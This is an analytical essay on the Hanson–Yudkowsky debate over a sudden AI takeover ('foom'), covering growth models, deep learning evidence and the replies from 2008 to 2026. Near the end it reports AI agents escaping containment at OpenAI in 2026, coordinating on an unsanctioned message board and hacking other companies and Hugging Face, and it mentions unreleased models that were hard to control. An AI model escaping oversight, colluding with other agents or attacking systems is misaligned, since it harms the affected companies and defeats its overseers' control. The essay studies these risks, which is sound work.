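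Yudkowsky answered the point about labor with the saying that nine women can't have a baby in one month. A company whose chips become a hundred times faster can run the same researchers a hundred times faster, run a hundred times as many, or do some of each. It will choose whatever works best, so it must gain at least as much as it would from speed alone. Hanson allowed that a reasonable model might treat speed differently in research than in other work.

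Yudkowsky's charge is mostly right about vetting. Economists had tested the parts of Hanson's model on human economies, but nobody had tested the whole model on an economy in which machines replace people, because there has never been one. Hanson's appeal to specialists adds little support, since the one he named was a colleague who had seen the paper and liked it. The two models may be equally new, but Hanson's is more complete. It includes wages, and machines that replace people job by job as the machines get cheaper, whereas Yudkowsky's has one variable and research that costs nothing. Growth economists later took up the subject. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* treats AI as the latest form of automation and examines what "singularities" would mean for growth.

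### The 2011 debate and the restatements of 2013

The two men debated in person in June 2011 at Jane Street Capital, a trading firm. The motion was that the first movers in an intelligence explosion would quickly control a much larger share of their new world than the first farmers or industrialists had of theirs. Yudkowsky argued for it. The audience favored the motion by 45 to 40 before the debate and opposed it by 33 to 32 afterwards, with many more people undecided. Hanson put "won" in quotation marks when he reported this, and noted that contrarians usually win such votes.

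Most of the evening was about architecture and content, Hanson's names for a mind's few basic design choices and its many separate pieces of knowledge and skill. Hanson compared a mind to New York City, which he said is good because of thousands of little things. He argued that a new city in the desert with a better street plan would not draw many people away. Yudkowsky thought intelligence was more like a car, a machine with a design and a function. He guessed that building a mind would take about ten more major insights, "probably not a hundred". Hanson conceded that brain emulation could produce a sudden local advantage. An emulation that is almost right doesn't work at all, so if computers were already cheap when a team got the first one working, that team could make a great many at once.

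The next month, in *Debating Yudkowsky*, Hanson listed his reasons for thinking that powerful insights about architecture are rare. He repeated that most innovation comes in small steps, and reported that older AI researchers saw nearly all new architectures as rearrangements of old ones. He also cited Eurisko, a program that could modify itself and that Yudkowsky admired. Eurisko stopped growing, and its author, Douglas Lenat, decided that it had known too little. Finally, Hanson wrote that most AI successes come when hardware gets cheap enough "to implement old methods more vigorously".

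Hanson gave his clearest account of his method in *Foom Debate, Again*, in February 2013. Yudkowsky had complained that Hanson treated the farming and industrial revolutions as the one true analogy. Hanson denied this, saying that the three past jumps in growth gave only a "useful, if weak" starting estimate and that no hidden law required the next one to resemble them. He argued that an AI's ability to redesign its own mind would be a new factor in growth, but that many dozens of factors had come and gone over a few million years, while overall growth had suddenly jumped only three times. He therefore thought one more factor was unlikely to cause a foom, unless concepts from growth economics gave some special reason to expect it.

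This is a better argument than the bare comparison with farming because Hanson says what would change his mind. But it doesn't make the chance negligible. If "many dozens" means a hundred, about 3% of new factors came with a jump. That is higher than the 1% he had given foom in 2008, although foom is less likely than a jump of any kind because it would also have to stay inside one system.

Yudkowsky moved toward economics the same year in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*. His central question was how much more work a mind gets back when it invests its work in better hardware or better methods of thinking. He proposed that each side write down its curves for these returns and say which ones history had already ruled out, and he called the subject an open problem. That concedes a good deal to Hanson, who had been asking since 2008 for a theory that someone could check against known cases.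 But Yudkowsky did not accept that economists already had the answer, and he still expected better algorithms to matter more than more hardware.

### The evidence from deep learning

While Hanson and Yudkowsky argued, AI researchers were turning to deep learning, in which large networks of simple units learn from examples. At first Hanson saw no reason to change his mind. In *The Age of Em*, his 2016 book on brain emulations, he wrote that in sixty years of AI research architecture had "only mattered modestly" for performance (quoted by Luke Muehlhauser). He thought the local intelligence explosion sounded like a comic-book plot.

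In October 2017 DeepMind published AlphaGo Zero, a program that started with only the rules of Go and played against itself. After three days it won 100 games to none against the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. Yudkowsky counted this as evidence for his side because the program played better without centuries of human Go knowledge. Hanson replied that he had always expected an occasional big gain, and that one in a single board game was little evidence about progress across all the tasks people do. It is also unusually easy to do without human knowledge in Go, because a computer can play millions of games against itself and determine with certainty who won each one.

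In 2019 Hanson argued that if AI progress comes in unusually large lumps, a few machine learning papers should get an unusually large share of the field's citations. He noted that citations are spread very similarly across other fields, and said a clear exception in recent machine learning would change his mind. This test follows his rule of checking a claim on familiar cases, but citations measure how much attention a paper gets, which may be a poor guide to how much it improves AI's abilities.

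*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a 2023 post on the forum LessWrong, scores the predictions from the debate that events had tested by then. It concludes that Hanson did a little better overall, though clear predictions were hard to find in the 700 pages.

Yudkowsky was right about Cyc, Lenat's later project, whose staff typed in millions of facts by hand. Yudkowsky said that if you replaced its English words with random symbols, you would see that it contained no knowledge of the real world. Hanson had called its knowledge base "truly spectacular" in 2008 and expected serious AI projects to import it, but today's leading systems don't use it.

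Hanson was right about computing power. In 2008 Yudkowsky suspected that a mind roughly as capable as a human could run on a desktop computer of the day, or even one from 1996. But the breakthrough of 2012, an image-recognition network called AlexNet, depended on graphics chips that made it possible to train a much larger network than before. For the next eight years the computing power behind leading systems doubled about every six months. Yudkowsky later argued that researchers needed so much computing power because they didn't know how to do without it. A commenter on the LessWrong post argued similarly that today's research papers would have helped the researchers of 2008 more than today's chips. Both may be right, but the decade that followed would still have surprised someone who believed Yudkowsky in 2008.

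Neither side clearly won the dispute over architecture and content. Hanson had said that a capable mind needs an enormous amount of content, and language models do learn from an enormous amount of human writing. But he had concluded from Lenat's work that people would have to enter the content by hand, and instead one fairly simple learning method absorbed it from text. In that respect, the result looks more like Yudkowsky's car than Hanson's city. Hanson also expected AI designs to converge on a standard, which would help improvements spread between projects, whereas Yudkowsky expected it to be hard to share anything between different AIs. Most leading systems now use the same design, the transformer, and an improvement to it can help with speech and images as well as text. Several commenters still gave this point to Yudkowsky, because companies mostly train each new model from scratch and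 can't easily transfer what one finished model has learned to another.

Hanson thought in 2008 that ems would probably come before hand-coded AI. By 2022 nobody had emulated a human brain, and AI programs could write essays and computer code. His guess that ems would arrive in two to six decades could still prove correct, but they looked much less likely to come first. Yudkowsky had the order right, though neither man had been very sure of his prediction.

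Neither man predicted the timing of AI progress well. In 2008 Yudkowsky refused to name a decade, and in 2021 he wrote that deep learning had scaled and generalized much earlier and faster than in the picture he had presented to Hanson. He took this as a sign that reality can be more extreme than his forecasts. It also suggests that his account of the causes was wrong in an important way, since the speed came from large companies buying more computing power, not from a self-improving program in a basement. Hanson was further off. He had asked AI researchers how far their own fields had come in twenty years, and in *The Age of Em* he reported a typical answer of 5 to 10% of the way to human ability. At that rate, the rest would take two to four centuries.

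None of this tested foom itself. Yudkowsky wrote in 2021 that he firmly expected it only once an AI was well above the level of the mathematician John von Neumann, and no system of the time came close. Hanson argued for waiting in two 2022 posts, *Foom Update* and *Why Not Wait on AI Risk?*. He said that people have usually worked out how to control powerful new things once they had examples in front of them, and that someone in the year 1000 could have done little to make cars safer. Waiting is sensible if AI improves across many projects at once, because the early failures will then be small enough to learn from. But if one system can pull far ahead before anyone notices, the first good example may come too late to help.

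## 2023 to 2026: Hanson's renewed criticism and the answers to it

OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT alarmed many people in the months after its release in late 2022, and some said that releasing such a system might have killed everyone. In *AI risk, again*, posted on 3 March, Hanson (2023) found it odd that chatbots had prompted this complaint. He thought they were especially unlike the machine in Yudkowsky's scenario, which improves itself, can do almost anything, makes its own plans and hides its intentions.

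Soon afterwards the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on risks from technology, called for a six-month pause in AI research. Yudkowsky argued in Time magazine for an indefinite worldwide shutdown. Hanson replied to both on 14 April in *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (2023), an essay for the online magazine Quillette. He ordered fears about AI from most to least reasonable and put foom last, giving it a probability of "much less than one percent", compared with his 2008 estimate of less than 1%.

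Hanson thought the most likely future was ordinary capitalism, but faster. In that future, many organizations supply AIs, and they test them because harmful products would expose them to liability and embarrassment. When an AI misbehaves, the harm falls mostly on its makers and customers. Hanson compared the worst cases to military coups, or to managers who steal from a firm's owners. He would extend liability law, and perhaps require insurance, where outsiders might suffer more than the people in charge.

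### What a foom would require

Hanson's main argument in both pieces is that a foom needs many unlikely things to happen together. The table combines his two lists.

| Condition | Hanson's reason for doubt |
|---|---|
| One AI finds a way to improve itself far faster than any earlier method | Most innovations are small, and very large jumps are rare |
| The method works on nearly all tasks and through many orders of magnitude | Few technologies improve abilities so broadly |
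| No rival gets the method in time | Projects seldom keep a powerful technology secret for long |
| The AI can coordinate its own enormous operations | Large organizations find this hard |
| It is an agent with goals of its own | Most useful computer systems are specialized tools |
| Its goals change radically as it grows | Nothing obvious makes values change with ability |
| Its owners don't notice in time | Owners test and monitor valuable systems heavily |

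Hanson has the most evidence on large jumps, broad technologies and secrecy, because he can point to a long history of inventions. But he wrote only that it isn't obvious that capable AIs become agents or that their values usually change, which leaves both quite possible.

Hanson did not put a number on each condition. Seven independent conditions with even odds would all hold a little under 1% of the time (1 in 128), but his conditions aren't independent. A commenter on *What are reasonable AI fears by Robin Hanson, 2023*, an Effective Altruism Forum post linking to the essay, pointed out that the first two are correlated. Speed also makes several of the others easier to meet, since rivals have less time to copy the advance and owners have less time to notice it. If the sudden method has a 10% chance and each of the other six conditions has an 80% chance once the earlier ones hold, the total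 is about 2.6%, several times Hanson's figure. His conclusion still holds if the chance of the sudden method is well below 1%, so his argument depends mostly on that estimate, and the other six conditions add less than they seem to.

Yudkowsky's side doesn't need all seven conditions either. An AI's goals don't have to change if they were wrong from the start, and the argument in the summary by Bensinger and colleagues requires only that a superintelligent AI very likely pursue wrong goals. The summary doesn't mention a lone project or a secret method, but it does rely on speed, because Bensinger and colleagues expect AI of human-level generality to lead quickly to AI far beyond that level. They point out that Go programs went from never beating the weakest professionals to never losing to the best within about a year.

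Much of the doubt about whether capable AIs would become agents has since gone, because customers wanted agents and companies built them. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) describes 2025 as the year in which products such as Claude Code and OpenAI Codex began to automate software tasks that take hours.

Hanson himself described a catastrophe without foom. In a "grabby" revolution, many AIs and their human allies seize other people's property, and most humans are killed or starve. He thought such a revolution was possible with or without AI, but unlikely. He argued that people mostly obey the law because they fear punishment, and that anyone who joins one seizure of property has to worry about becoming the target of the next. This is a sensible reason to expect restraint from AIs that the law can punish and that have rivals of similar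 strength, but a weaker one for AIs that together are much stronger than everyone else. Hanson's figure of less than 1% is his estimate for Yudkowsky's scenario, not for every way in which AI could kill people.

### The podcasts of 2023

Hanson explained on two podcasts why he found the sudden method so unlikely. Both episodes followed an appearance by Yudkowsky on Bankless, a show mainly about cryptocurrency. Yudkowsky took part in neither, so listeners heard each man's case at length but not his answers to the other. The commentator Richard Hanania wrote in *Robin Hanson Says You're Going to Live* that he had wanted both men on but couldn't get Yudkowsky. Bankless' *Eliezer is Wrong. We're NOT Going to Die with Robin Hanson* (17 April 2023) was billed as a sequel to the Yudkowsky episode.

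Hanania read out "The Betterness Explosion", a parody Hanson had written in 2011. In it, somebody discovers a theory of betterness, uses it to become better at everything, including improving the theory, and soon rules the world. Hanson explained that some concepts correspond to a thing we can adjust, while others only sum up what we want. For example, nobody looks for a single thing to adjust that would make the world nicer. If "intelligence" just means being able to do many mental tasks, he said, it resembles a firm's wealth, and Walmart can't become much richer merely by deciding to. He asked by what process an AI would raise its own intelligence.

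This is a more useful version of Hanson's 2008 complaint about untested concepts, because it specifies what Yudkowsky needs to supply. Deep learning has provided part of it. Developers have found that training a model with more computing power and data makes it better at many different tasks, which is something like a knob for intelligence. But turning the knob takes months and a great deal of money, and an AI can't do it just by thinking.

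When Hanania suggested that an AI might think a million times faster than people, Hanson answered that doubling the number of researchers would not double economic growth, and neither would doubling their speed. The second claim doesn't follow from the first because, as Yudkowsky pointed out in 2008, some steps in research have to wait for others.

Hanson argued more convincingly that an AI would need a lot of specific knowledge. Douglas Lenat, an AI researcher whose work Hanson had long cited, thought of knowledge as a hierarchy from the very general to the very specific, with most of the useful knowledge near the specific end. To run a coal plant you need some thermodynamics, but you also need to know where the pipes run and what the staff are like. People built working steam engines before they worked out thermodynamics. An AI would have to get such details from someone's data or from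 its own dealings with the world, and Hanson thought those dealings would be slow.

He used the same point to explain why stories of a quick takeover so often involve nanotechnology. A new tank or missile needs a factory, which can take years to build. A machine that places atoms one by one could in theory copy itself quickly, so it fits a story in which the takeover has to happen within a week. Hanson accepted that physics allows such machines. But nearly forty years after the engineer Eric Drexler described them, nobody had built one, and he doubted that calculation alone would be enough to do so.

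Hanson was less convincing on hidden plans. He imagined a firm whose taxi-scheduling program secretly plots to take over the world, and asked where all the code for the plot would be and how the programmers could have missed it. That is hard to answer for ordinary software, but nobody writes a neural network's plans as lines of code. Training adjusts billions of numbers, and the developers can't simply read them to find out what the system will do.

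He also told Hanania that bursts of excitement about automation had come every thirty years or so since the 1930s. One of them had drawn him out of graduate school and into AI research, and he said he had been "duped". He expected another burst in thirty years, and said that ChatGPT was not close to doing most of what a human mind can do. He was right about ChatGPT, but the comparison with earlier bursts looks much worse in 2026, when AI agents do a substantial share of the work at the companies that make them.

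Hanson thought that even if AI did pose a serious danger, it was better to wait, save resources and watch for a concrete system that showed the problem.

### Fear of the future

Hanson also tried to explain why so many people found the danger believable. In *AI Fear Is Mostly Fear of Future* (2023), he wrote that he had spent four decades among futurists and had seen people turn from vague optimism to discomfort whenever someone described a distant future in plausible detail. He argued that most people protect themselves by treating such futures as science fiction, and that ChatGPT made this harder by letting them picture a world in which machines fill many important roles.

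Hanson argued that our descendants would not have shared our values even without AI. Human cultures vary enormously and have changed at roughly the pace of technology, and he expected that pace to rise more than fiftyfold within a century or so. Our descendants would then differ greatly from us, and if this happened soon enough, we would still be alive and weaker than they were. He saw three main differences in a foom: the descendants are machines, the change comes much faster, and a single AI has less reason than a whole society to respect the property of obsolete humans.

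A commenter objected that the post passed over another difference, that all humans die in a foom. Hanson had partly anticipated this in an addition to the post, where he noted that people who fear AI more than their own descendants must think those descendants far less likely to kill the generation before them, and asked how sure they were. Most people are probably fairly sure, since children grow up among their parents and depend on them. But Hanson had asked people on Twitter why they expected human descendants to share so much more of their values, and reported that they couldn't explain much.

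In the Quillette essay, Hanson called the fear of AI a kind of "othering", in which a group treats outsiders as dangerous because they seem different and refuses to trade or negotiate with them. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith takes the charge seriously in *Does AI risk "other" the AIs?* (2024). He reads Yudkowsky's story as one in which the humans want extreme control over the future just as the AIs do, and he thinks people have good reason to be wary of anyone who wants that. He finds parts of Hanson's critique implausible but thinks it points to a real discomfort.

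None of this bears on whether a foom will happen, because people can fear something for bad reasons and still be right. Hanson's theory is also doubtful as an account of Yudkowsky. Another commenter replied that people like himself and Yudkowsky welcome new technology in general and make an exception for superhuman AI. The theory may explain why the public became receptive in 2023, but Yudkowsky had been making the argument long before ChatGPT.

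### The replies

Most of the direct replies to Hanson came from people other than Yudkowsky. In *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, the blogger Liron Shapira asked how anyone is supposed to know when a trend applies. Nobody would consult the history of economic growth to find out whether a 100-megaton bomb dropped on New York would kill all of humanity. You would have to work out what the bomb does before you could know that the growth trend was irrelevant.

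The example supports Yudkowsky's old point that we choose our past cases by thinking about causes. It also fits Hanson's rule that we should first show that a concept works on familiar cases, because physicists had tested many bombs before anyone had to calculate the effects of a larger one. Nobody has observed a smaller foom that could serve as such a test. A commenter who was evidently Hanson complained similarly that Shapira called Hanson's growth rates arbitrary but offered no other basis for estimating them.

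Others disputed the trend itself. Hanson had written that large parts of the world grew together in the three great transitions, and that no tiny part suddenly exterminated the rest. A commenter on the LessWrong post *I don't get it, seriously I do not understand* answered that humans began as perhaps a few thousand individuals in East Africa, and that the other human-like species are now gone. Farming started among at most a million people in Mesopotamia, and industry among a few million in Britain. This is a fair correction about how small the beginnings were, but the early humans and farmers spread over thousands of years, so the examples give little support to a takeover within days.

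Another commenter there questioned Hanson's estimate that the next transition would last about a decade, which Hanson thought left plenty of time for testing to reveal problems. The estimate comes from three earlier transitions, too few to estimate a duration very accurately. The same commenter doubted that an AI would have the coordination problems of a large firm. Training can adjust every part of a neural network toward one objective, whereas Microsoft's chief executive can't adjust his employees' brains to raise the share price.

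The most useful exchange under Shapira's post was about whether anyone would notice an AI becoming dangerous. Shapira had answered several of Hanson's conditions by saying that a superintelligent AI would easily overcome them. A commenter objected that the AI becomes superintelligent only after the foom, so its intelligence can't explain why its owners failed to stop it earlier. This is a good objection to Shapira's argument, but another commenter explained the failure without assuming superintelligence. According to this commenter, nobody had a reliable way to measure the dangerous abilities, developers had no automatic cut-off to stop training when one appeared, and a company that did see a warning might decide to go on.

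Events in 2026 tested that answer. According to Yudkowsky and colleagues, AI agents began breaking loose inside OpenAI in May, soon reached the internet, and hacked other companies in July. OpenAI gave a partial account only at the end of July. METR (August 2026), an independent evaluator, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and about 700 had joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

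Hanson had expected owners to monitor valuable AIs closely because misbehavior would cost them money. OpenAI had that incentive, but its monitoring didn't prevent the attack. The agents also coordinated in large numbers, which Hanson had expected to be difficult. But they came nowhere near taking over the world, and the failure gave researchers a concrete case to study, which is roughly the early warning Hanson had advised people to wait for.

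Shapira debated Hanson in person for two hours in 2024 on his podcast, Doom Debates. In *Robin Hanson AI X-Risk Debate Highlights and Analysis*, he reported that many viewers liked the debate, but that critics thought it came across more as an interview. He had asked many questions about Hanson's worldview and added some of his own arguments only afterwards.

In September 2025, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, a colleague at MIRI, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a bestseller that presented Yudkowsky's case to the general public. Clara Collier reviewed it for the magazine Asterisk in *More Was Possible*, and found it more up to date and accessible than their earlier writing but "significantly less coherent". She thought it largely repeated the story of a sudden takeoff that Yudkowsky had told between 2005 and 2008. If so, the book doesn't meet Hanson's oldest request, which was to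 support the sudden takeoff with evidence from cases we already know.

### Feedback: is AI speeding up AI research?

By late 2026 there was some direct evidence on whether AI speeds up its own development. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, OpenAI (November 2026) estimated that in October its agents completed without help 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models to users.

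These numbers show that AI now does real research work and that its share rose quickly, but not how much faster research became. If all research consisted of such tasks, and the agents did their share instantly while people did the rest at the old speed, research would go about 1.3 times as fast at 23% and 1.9 times as fast at 46%. The true gain is probably smaller, because researchers choose which tasks to hand over, and experiments still need time and computing power. The same arithmetic also gives Yudkowsky some support, because at 90% the speed-up would be tenfold. A steady rise in the agents' share could therefore produce modest gains for a long time and then very large ones, unless something else held research back.

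Decrypt reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026) that Google DeepMind had found no significant speed-up in its own progress. AI wrote most of the company's production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes, and the company's index of AI capability had risen at a steady rate. Hanson would expect this, since he had always said that many feedback loops together usually produce steady growth. But this is one company's measurement, and it can't show that the rate will stay steady once people contribute less.

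A few weeks later Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of DeepMind's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the company's recent gains, according to The News International (November 2026) in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*. Both statements can be true. If each advance takes more work than the last, a company may need a great deal of help from AI just to keep improving at the same rate. Kavukcuoglu's remark doesn't include a number for the size of the effect, so we can't tell from it whether recursive self-improvement is strong enough to make progress accelerate.

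Many people who expect such a loop no longer expect a foom in Yudkowsky's original form. *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, a guide from the career-advice organization 80,000 Hours, says that few people now find an overnight takeoff plausible, because experiments and training runs take time, but that a takeoff over months is possible. Part of its case is that the number of AI chips made each year has been doubling roughly annually, so a world able to run 270 million AIs one year could run about 540 million the next. This extremely fast growth would depend on chip factories and power plants owned by many firms, which is closer to Hanson's picture of a whole economy speeding up than to one machine pulling ahead.

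### Locality: does the progress stay in one place?

The public models give Hanson his best recent evidence on locality. If major advances stayed inside the company that made them, one company should by now have a large and lasting lead. But in *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (November 2026), the independent tester Artificial Analysis ranked models from three different companies in the first three places: Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's new Gemini 4 Neon, in that order. As a coding agent, Neon scored about as well as Fable 5.2 at roughly half the cost per task.

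But close competition can't rule out a later foom, because a foom is supposed to begin with a system that doesn't stand out. It shows only that recent methods spread quickly or that several companies found them independently. A ranking of public models also omits unreleased ones.

Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (November 2026) that both companies have unreleased models that are far more powerful than their public ones and were hard to contain or control in internal tests. So companies can keep a strong system to themselves for some time, and outsiders can't judge from public rankings how far ahead anyone is. But at least two rivals had such models at the same time, which suggests that the hidden advances weren't confined to one project. Their employees had also noticed the danger, as Hanson said owners would, though some thought the problem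 could be fixed and others wanted training to stop.
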